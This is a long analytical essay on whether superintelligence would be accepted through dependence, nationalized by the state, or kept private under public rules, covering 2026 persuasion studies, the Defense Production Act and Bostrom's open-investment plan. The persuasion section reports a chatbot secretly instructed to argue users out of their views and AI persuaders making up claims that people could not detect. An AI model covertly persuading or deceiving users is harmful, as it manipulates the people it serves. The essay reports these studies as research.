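Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water supply, welfare payments and hospital rotas. In the first year, the old staff could take over again in a weekend. By the fifteenth year, those staff have retired and nobody has trained to replace them. Residents might vote by the same margin in both years to keep the system. The first vote would be good evidence of consent, but by the second nobody else could run the services, so that vote would mostly show that residents wanted the services to continue.

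*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a more resigned kind of acceptance. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived. He no longer expected to have a choice, though he had not consented to such rule and did not yet depend on such a system.

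Dependence may matter more than consent in forecasting political toleration, because it also affects officials. A government that wanted to shut down the city's system in year fifteen would have to explain why the hospitals had stopped working. But dependence cannot by itself give a system the right to rule, even in Raz's theory, where that right depends on whether people do better by following the authority. If the alternative has got worse only because the system displaced it, the fact that people do better under the system is little evidence that it has the right to rule.

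### Could a system talk people into accepting it?

People might also accept a superintelligence because it persuaded them to. Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how well current AI systems persuade.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

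| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI still beat the debaters after they had been coached with it, but it did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its advantage seemed to come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. Accuracy had little to do with it, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

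The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give money to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

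Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. Registered voters from three US states spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group kept the normal chatbot. Another got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the normal chatbot and had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

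The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would mean shifts of 1 percentage point (too small to distinguish from zero) and 21 points. The hidden arguments rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered one. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because people whose earlier chats suggested more openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, yet changed their minds no more.

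Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it and their use of it did not measurably fall, although the researchers were paying everyone to keep chatting. Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could go further, for example by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to.

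The two studies are consistent. Current AI is very persuasive in a long conversation about a particular subject, but such conversations are rare in everyday use. This makes it less likely that a superintelligence could quietly persuade a whole population to accept it, at least by the methods tested. It would have much better opportunities to persuade officials. A minister with an AI adviser would have long, detailed exchanges about the decision she had to make, which is close to the setting where Hackenburg and colleagues found AI most persuasive. The votes of a few hundred legislators might be enough to widen a system's mandate.

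No one knows how much better a superintelligence would be at persuading people. If AI's current advantage comes from the amount of text it produces, people's reading speed limits that advantage, and a more capable system would need another method, such as knowing which single fact would change a particular person's mind. It might not have to argue at all, since someone whose AI doctor had caught her cancer early would need little persuading to trust its successor.

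### Resistance and rival systems

One of the two main objections to this forecast is that people fight back when they can see what they are losing. Open proposals to hand power to AI already provoke this reaction. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know it is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. However, dependence on AI can grow without any such proposal.

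People are more likely to resist lost jobs than lost influence. Resistance to job losses could still be enough, since a law that protected jobs by slowing automation would also slow the loss of influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which angry voters could interrupt. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn both policy and public opinion against such laws. Their prediction is plausible, but the side with more money sometimes loses political fights.

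*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more broadly that writers on the far future underestimate the ordinary tools of liberal societies and pay too little attention to how institutions shape events. But Kulveit and colleagues could agree that elections and courts work well now, since they argue that these would weaken later. If they are right, liberal institutions have the best chance of preventing dependence by acting early, while governments still need their citizens.

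The other reply is that competing AI systems would expose manipulation. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions over time and look for changes. Companies would also have an obvious motive to publicize a competitor's bias. This protection would work best against a system that favoured one party or product, and less well against a bias that all the companies shared, such as a tendency to recommend more use of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models would argue for.

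Even if people came to depend completely on superintelligence, they might not accept the company that owned it. Britain and France nationalized their electricity industries in the 1940s, when neither country could do without electricity.

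## The view that the state would take control

People who expect a government to take over a superintelligence usually base their argument on armed force rather than economic dependence. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. A system that could design weapons, break into enemy networks and plan military campaigns would give its private owner something close to an army. While the company was still building the system, the state would hold nearly all the physical power. Police could enter the datacentre and courts could jail the executives. A government that understood this would act then, because it might not be able to later.

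The forecast doesn't require the state to own anything. In 2022 much of the Ukrainian army communicated through Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The Pentagon responded the next year by signing a contract with SpaceX. It seems to have cared more about reliable service than about who owned the company.

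### The Project and its softer rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this forecast in 2024. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some kind of project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. He calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up.

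Aschenbrenner expects officials to move late and then very fast, as they did with Covid. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. In 1941 a US committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months before the full effort began that December.

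The state might become alarmed about AI if a model helped novices make bioweapons, or if it discovered that China had been stealing from American laboratories. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly already penetrated all the leading American laboratories. It also cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

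The project Aschenbrenner describes would not necessarily be strict nationalization. He imagines the companies merging more or less "voluntarily", perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and working for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power. The government would keep the military uses for itself. Once the danger had passed, companies would sell civilian versions, as Boeing used what it learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner.

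Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but many of his reasons explain why a government project would be better than the alternative. For example, he argues that no chief executive should have what amounts to the nuclear button, and that companies in a race can't be trusted to slow down for safety. These reasons support the forecast only if officials come to share them. His point about spying is better evidence for the forecast, because senators who cared nothing for AI safety would still react to a theft by China. In December 2026, with a year or two left in the period his forecast covers, the leading companies were still separate, privately owned and competing.

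Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke forecast a different outcome in 2024, which they called soft nationalization. They expected security worries to drive each new step, with full ownership only as a last resort. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built AI into the rest of their businesses, so taking their AI divisions would have caused enormous legal and financial trouble. Officials wanted cyber capabilities, protection from spies and a way to keep technology from China, and they could get all of these without owning the companies.

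These obstacles would matter much less in an emergency. A government that believed China was six months from superintelligence probably wouldn't be deterred by a fall in the stock market. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly over how frightened officials will become and how quickly, and less over the result, since Aschenbrenner's contractor-like project would also count as a late stage of soft nationalization.

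Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of policy levers. Arranged roughly from weakest to strongest, the main possibilities are:

| Lever | What the state gains | What the company keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting and outside tests | Knowledge of what the models can do | All its decisions |
| Security rules and staff vetting | Protection against theft, and a say over who does the work | Its research agenda and its sales |
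| Limits on customers and releases | A veto over who may use a model | Research, and sales to approved customers |
| Priority contracts | First use of a model | Its other customers, after a wait |
| Control of computing power | A say over who can train the next model | Its shares and existing models |
| A large shareholding with board seats | Part of the profits, and votes on strategy and leadership | Private management, on a shorter lead |
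| A joint national project | Direction of the research itself | Shares and civilian products |
| Full ownership | Everything, including the power to close it | Nothing, though its owners may get compensation |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, predicts that Washington will increase its control in similar steps and says it has already started. Formal seizure "remains a crisis option". Four kinds of event could make it more likely: a model crosses a recognized danger threshold, officials learn of a major advance too late, the armed forces come to depend on a company's models, or China makes a breakthrough.

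According to the same analysis, China is farther from formal nationalization than many Americans assume, because Beijing needs it less. Chinese officials can already allocate computing power, steer firms through state contracts and require companies to register their models. An outright takeover could drive away the engineers who make a laboratory valuable. Even in a crisis over Taiwan, according to the Review, tighter licensing and direct instructions would probably come before any change of ownership.

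### What US law allows

An American president who wanted to use the stronger powers would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its first title lets the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones. Schadlow's *Rebooting Defense Production Act* gives the example of an arms manufacturer getting copper before other buyers. Applied to AI, this would give the government priority access to the same model that everyone else uses. The president can also make companies accept contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War but has rarely used the allocation power since.

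On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that how far the Act's powers legally extend to AI depends on what the government demands.

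If the government demands the same Claude without the contract's restrictions, officials can say that only the terms of sale have changed, not the product. The Act allows allocation "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. Anthropic can reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government on this point.

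Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals would be much harder to defend, because the retrained model looks like a new product. The Act doesn't clearly require a company to make something it doesn't already make, and the Supreme Court has grown reluctant to find vast powers in vague laws. Retraining also raises the unsettled free-speech question of whether a company expresses its own values through how it trains a model.

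Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, since a believable threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour. Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency ruling.

Congress may narrow these powers. A bill described in Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would let the president use the first title only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0. The president declares national emergencies, so the restriction would be weaker than it sounds. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that President Trump invoked the Act again on 22 October.

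Export controls can stop a model's use almost overnight, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country counts as an export, so the controls can apply to a company's own staff as well as its customers. But they don't let the government direct the company's research or use the model.

Secrecy law has a large gap for AI. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose an invention in a patent application if publishing it would harm national security, but an AI company can keep a training method as a trade secret and never apply for a patent. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's private research therefore stays outside the classification system until the company takes on government work, so officials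 have a good reason to offer it such work.

None of these laws lets the president simply take an AI company. The 1950 Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. President Truman had tried to seize property without relying on such a law in April 1952, when American troops were fighting in Korea and a steel strike was hours away. He ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that his power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. Congress had considered giving presidents a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and had decided against it.

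The ruling gives AI companies only partial protection. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, on which later courts have relied heavily, said that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress and strongest when he acts with its authorization. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways under a law Congress had passed the year before. The government ran them for 26 months, guaranteed the owners an income based on their past earnings, and then gave the railways back. A frightened Congress could pass a similar law for AI.

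The government would still have to pay for an AI company it took over, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. That normally means market value, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading AI company. The government could pay much less if it waited until a company was in trouble. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve lent the failing insurer AIG up to $85 billion, and the government got a stake of almost 80% in return.

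### Taking the computers and leaving the company

A government could also end private development of frontier models without buying shares in the companies that build them. Training one takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and few companies have that many. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president might use the allocation power to reserve this computing capacity for a government project.

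The president would have to find that computing power was scarce and essential to defence, and that the government couldn't get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. He would then order chipmakers and datacentre owners to supply the national project first. A private AI company would keep its name, staff, customers and existing models, but it couldn't train new ones. Before long it would be selling an outdated product, and its best researchers would have to join the project to keep working on the strongest models.

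The government might not owe the company compensation. During the Second World War it closed gold mines to free workers for mines that produced more useful metals. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. A court might be less likely to side with the government in peacetime, especially if the order shut down one company and spared its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the plan as contested in practice, above all if Congress or the courts haven't approved it. The plan also wouldn't affect chips in other countries.

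### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress has created a state monopoly over a new technology once before. A year after Hiroshima, the Atomic Energy Act moved the bomb project from the army to a civilian commission. It made the government the owner of all fissionable material and, with small exceptions for research, of the plants that produced it. The Act also banned patents on atomic weapons and treated information about making them as secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

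Private companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford under a government contract. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel.

The precedent shows that Congress can act within a year once it has seen what a technology can do. But the Act took very little from anyone, because the government had already paid for the plants and owned them. Private investors have paid for most of the work on AI and would lose something they own. AI hardware is also much harder to separate from ordinary life than plutonium is. The Cairo Review reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says it makes no sense to treat his chips like atomic bombs, because they are used in video games, logistics and medical imaging.

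Secrecy didn't preserve the American nuclear monopoly for long either. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. If AI methods leaked as quickly, the government could lose its lead even if it owned every American AI laboratory.

### Calls and warnings in 2026

Until recently, most people who discussed nationalizing AI were researchers speculating about the future. In 2026 people on both the left and the right called for some form of public ownership, though they wanted different things from it.

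The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants confiscation. When readers took his October column as a call for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners "should get nothing". He regards AI as a question of sovereignty and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to carry out the confiscation. Current law doesn't allow the Act to be used this way, because its requisition power has lapsed and the Fifth Amendment requires payment.

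A second proposal from outside government is Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). It recommends that, if investors decide these companies can't earn a growing return, the US turn them into government agencies that produce AI as a public good. This plan fits the law more easily than Ackerman's, because a company that investors have abandoned is cheap to buy.

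President Trump has talked about buying shares. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Masnick, 2026) quotes his hope of creating "almost a partnership with the American public" and cites reports that OpenAI was discussing a 5% government stake. A stake of that size would bring in money but very little control, and it would give the government a financial interest in the success of a company it was supposed to regulate. The Cato Institute (2026) objects to government stakes and notes with concern that the idea has support on both left and right.

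Some Republicans have considered stronger measures. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Review takes this as early contingency planning. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, warned in 2026 that AI companies were inviting nationalization. According to the Review, company leaders strengthen the case for state control each time they compare their product to a weapon or say that it could decide the fate of civilization.

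Opposition also crosses party lines. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects government control on free-market grounds. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supports the Defense Production Act but objected to Hegseth's threat. In a statement reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), she said Congress hadn't passed the Act so that Trump and Hegseth could "extort American companies".

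These are mostly demands, and support from a few writers and politicians doesn't make nationalization likely. But they make Washington's attachment to free markets seem a smaller obstacle than it did in 2024, when Cheng and Katzke could reasonably point to it. After a serious incident, a president of either party could find supporters for a takeover. Those supporters might then spend months arguing over whether to pay the owners, who should run the company and what its purpose should be.

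### Could the government run what it had taken?

The economist Tyler Cowen says the US government could not nationalize the main AI companies and then run them effectively. He included this in a list of constraints on the government in *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, published on Marginal Revolution in June 2026, soon after the export controls on Anthropic's models. He also wrote that the government needs the companies to stay in business, wants their stock market launches to go reasonably well and has to keep ahead of China. Cowen doesn't explain why the government couldn't run the companies effectively, but he mentions elsewhere in the list that foreigners make up a significant share of their best staff. A government project that required security clearances would lose many of them.

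jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, gives the fullest account of how a takeover could fail. The writer spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory and starts from the assumption that a determined government will find some legal way to get what it wants. The trouble is that much of the knowledge needed to build the best models exists only in the heads of a small number of researchers. They know which experiments to trust and what to do when a training run goes wrong for no obvious reason. Many are already rich, and California law lets them leave for a competitor at any time. Meta hired top researchers from rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still hasn't caught up.

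The essay describes a scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to produce a version of Claude without its refusals. The company complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual because employees stop staying late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to be rebuilt. Investors notice that the government can take what they paid for, so the company struggles to raise money for the computing power it has already promised to buy. The government guarantees those commitments in return for board seats and brings in more classified work, which slows the company further. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind, while the best models come from somewhere else.

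The argument is strongest when the government tries to take over one company in peacetime and the staff can move to another nearby. If the state took over all the leading companies, researchers who wanted to stay at the frontier would have to go abroad, and export controls could limit what they were allowed to share there. Fear of an enemy might also keep them at work. Many of the scientists at Los Alamos were refugees who joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build the bomb first.

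jhallard offers a more serious reply to the staff-exit argument. AI companies are trying to automate as much of their own research as they can, and every researcher they can do without is one fewer who can threaten to leave. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks when the government squeezes it. One that depends on 15 executives overseeing automated research starts to look like a defence contractor, and the government has decades of experience with those. It can replace executives, investigate them or put its own people on the board. The essay suggests that the government might therefore simply wait, and considers this perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run. Nobody knows how far the automation will go, and the last 50 researchers could turn out to be impossible to replace.

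Waiting would be risky for the government too. Officials could most easily take over a company once AI systems were doing most of the research, but an intelligence explosion could also begin then. If it did, the 15 executives would control a system that was improving every week, and officials would have much less time to act than they had planned.

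## The view that it would stay in private hands under public rules

A government that could seize an AI company might still prefer to leave it with its owners. Privately owned companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman build most of America's advanced weapons. The government usually holds none of their shares, but it is their main customer, it decides which employees get security clearances, and it can block foreign buyers. People who expect superintelligence to stay private imagine a similar arrangement, in which the company keeps its owners but the government decides what the company may do.

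### A company that anyone could buy into

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped draw up the twelve criteria for policy on superintelligence, has since written the fullest plan for private ownership. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines a listed American company, AGI Corp, with shares that people, pension funds and governments worldwide can buy. Rival states could also invest, perhaps up to 20% each. All shares would carry a claim on profits, but a Class A share might have one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. Founders might get some of the Class C shares.

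The US government would regulate AGI Corp as it does other companies, but probably much more closely. It could block an unsafe product, halt work on stronger models until the company met certain standards, and vet technical staff. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes, or force foreign shareholders to sell. Ideally, it would write these promises into laws and treaties.

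The company could also protect itself by putting datacentres in several countries. In the most exotic version, each country would hold a cryptographic key, and the datacentres would run only while enough countries kept sending signed messages. No single country could shut the company down, but two-thirds of them acting together could.

Bostrom doesn't choose between one leading company and several. If there were one, governments would help it get far ahead, for example by restricting its rivals' access to advanced chips and by letting it buy those rivals despite antitrust law. A company with a long lead could pause to test its safeguards without being overtaken. With several companies, competition would lower prices, and no single firm would have as much influence over how AI affected the world. But a company that refused to sell something harmful might lose the sale to a competitor.

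### How close the present comes

According to Bostrom, the world in 2025 already roughly matched the version with several companies. Alphabet, Meta and the main chip suppliers were on the stock market. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, but he thought large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate a stake. He therefore offers the model partly as a reason to resist nationalization, which would move the world further from that model. He says he doesn't hold the view with great conviction and mainly wants it available for comparison.

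Ownership has since become much more open to the public. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for ordinary investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

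Bostrom's model needs a host government that visibly restrains itself, but in 2026 Washington was testing how much pressure it could apply. The defence secretary threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, and export controls stopped the use of two of its models.

### What a million shares would buy

If a pension fund for 100,000 Portuguese nurses had bought one million Anthropic shares at the first day's closing price of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), it would have paid about $97 million, or $970 per nurse, for roughly 0.006% of the company. If Anthropic's value then grew tenfold, each nurse's stake would be worth $9,700. That is less than a year's pay, so it wouldn't make up for losing a career to AI.

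The shares would give the fund almost no control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic has five classes of stock and that the public can buy only one of them. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. All the shares sold to the public together carry the other 49.9%. A trust with five seats holds another special share, which lets it elect a majority of the board. In its filing, Anthropic warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

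So if Anthropic decided to sell hospitals a nursing system that the fund's members thought dangerous, the fund could win over every other public shareholder and still lose the vote. It would have a chance only if the founders disagreed among themselves, because their votes follow the public's when a majority of them can't agree on a position. The founders lose their voting share once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, but that wouldn't put the public in charge either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects that the trust would then run the company. For now, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

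The fund would have a few legal rights. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' interests against "the long-term benefit of humanity", as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. Under Delaware law, anyone with $2 million of such a company's listed shares can sue if the directors ignore that duty. But the directors will normally win if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and made a choice that a person of sound judgement could have approved.

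Anthropic's structure is consistent with Bostrom's model, which allows founders extra votes. He says only that profits and votes should ideally both be spread widely. He notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies, and compares this to representative democracy, in which many people choose the few who decide. The comparison is reasonable for an asset manager, since savers can move their money to another one, but much weaker for founders whom shareholders can't vote out.

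### Against a Manhattan Project or a CERN

Bostrom defends his plan by comparing it with others that governments might realistically adopt. A project owned by the US government would leave out everyone except Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity. He measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would have one of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal part in it.

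The calculation is fair for profits but seems misleading for influence, to which Bostrom also applies it. Under a voting arrangement like Anthropic's, about a dozen founders and trustees hold the decisive powers, which would put the coefficient for influence very close to 1. Well over 200 million Americans could at least vote for the government that ran a national project. Bostrom replies that such a project might not stay under democratic control. Harry Truman, as vice-president, didn't learn of the Manhattan Project until after Roosevelt died.

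He also considers two international models. CERN is the physics laboratory that European states run together. Intelsat was a satellite consortium whose member governments had votes roughly in proportion to what they invested and used.

| Arrangement | Owners | Who could refuse a dangerous step | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | The company or its host government | Influence follows wealth |
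| Manhattan Project for AI | One government | That government alone | Excludes the rest of the world |
| CERN for AI | Member states jointly | The member states | Hard to keep secrets with staff from many countries |
| Intelsat for AI | Governments that invest | The member governments | Needs a treaty and a great deal of public money |

Bostrom grants that other countries might find an official partnership between governments more dignified than investing in a foreign corporation, and that it would let them keep profits the United States would otherwise tax. But he thinks that negotiating one would take too long, and that these countries would be better protected as investors under American law than as allies relying on an American promise. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war. The Atomic Energy Act ended it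 in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. Even a ratified treaty gives way in US courts if Congress later passes a conflicting law, but the Fifth Amendment entitles foreign shareholders to compensation if the government takes their property.

One of Bostrom's examples shows that this right may be of little use to someone who wants influence. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty in 1868 and seized the land within a decade, after prospectors found gold. The Supreme Court did not apply the Fifth Amendment until 1980, when it awarded about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A country that had bought into AGI Corp to have a say in superintelligence could similarly have a sound claim to money but no way to regain its influence.

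### Thierer's case against government control

Bostrom likes private ownership partly because it could spread the gains. In his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer defends it because he expects politicians to abuse any control they get. He objects to government shareholdings and profit-sharing "partnerships" as well as to outright government ownership.

One of Thierer's examples is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer expects officials with similar power over an AI company to interfere in what its models tell people. He points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump. But the FCC didn't own any of those broadcasters,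 so the example counts against some kinds of public rules as well as against public ownership.

Thierer argues on economic grounds that many companies should be free to try their ideas, because nobody knows in advance which will work. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which firms and methods to support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing officials. The public had never heard of some of today's leading AI developers until a few years ago, and he thinks newcomers like them would struggle in a market that officials managed.

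Thierer draws on the history of earlier industries. For decades, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. The economist Alfred Kahn had argued in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later brought him in to deal with the board, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would work. Thierer describes a similar history in broadcasting and communications, where licences and price controls protected monopolies, and contrasts it with the internet, where companies could experiment without asking permission. The Cato Institute also argues that light regulation has worked well for American technology.

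The economist Carl Benedikt Frey supports part of this history in the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025). He finds that French planning and Italian state-owned firms handled predictable progress well but coped badly with fast, uncertain change. Southern Europe stagnated during the computer revolution. But Frey also credits the US government with opening markets through antitrust action, which pushed IBM to sell its products separately and broke up the telephone company AT&T. Thierer could accept this, since he favours rules that apply to every industry, but it means the freedom he admires came partly from forceful government action.

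None of these industries gave a private owner the means to threaten the state. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, and Congress made them a government monopoly.

Thierer recommends a policy, but his evidence arguably supports a forecast he would dislike. He reports that the Trump administration had obtained stakes or special shares in a dozen companies in about a year. If politicians enjoy this kind of control as much as he believes, they will probably want it most over the most powerful technology.

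### People without shares

Many people in poor countries have no savings to invest. Bostrom accepts that each of them would have very little influence, and asks what they would get from a realistic alternative. Governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares on their behalf. If AI made the host country rich enough, foreign aid worth a fraction of one percent of its GDP could also pay for a great deal. But unlike shareholders, aid recipients have no legal claim, so the donor can stop giving at any time.

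Some American politicians want to give the public shares directly. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the large AI companies, held by a public wealth fund. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* that Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Sanders privately that he also wanted the public to own equity but couldn't support 50%. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that government stakes have "civic dividends" that critics overlook.

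A fund that bought its shares on the market would fit Bostrom's model easily. If the government took half of each company without paying, that would be the kind of expropriation he wants to prevent. A fund for Americans would not benefit the Portuguese nurses.

The writer Wei Dai has the opposite worry, that the plan would give founders and early investors enormous rewards for work that he thinks has made human extinction more likely (summarized in Algon, 2025, *Open Global Investment*). Each of Anthropic's founders has about 240 million shares, worth some $23 billion after the first day of trading, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Bostrom replies that governments shouldn't retroactively punish people who followed the existing rules. He says they could still add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but he would treat a rate close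 to 100% as confiscation.

### If the government changes its mind

Bostrom himself explains why an AI company would be easier to seize than an arms manufacturer. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. An AI company would employ few people for its size, voters might blame it for mass unemployment, and its profits could be immense. His main remedy is to let influential people at home and abroad own shares, so they would lose money if the government seized it.

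This would probably help in ordinary times. Foreign investors in mines and power stations already look for local business families as partners for the same reason. But shareholders' fear of losing money might have little influence on a president who believed that the country's survival was at stake, and the government could buy off the most influential owners.

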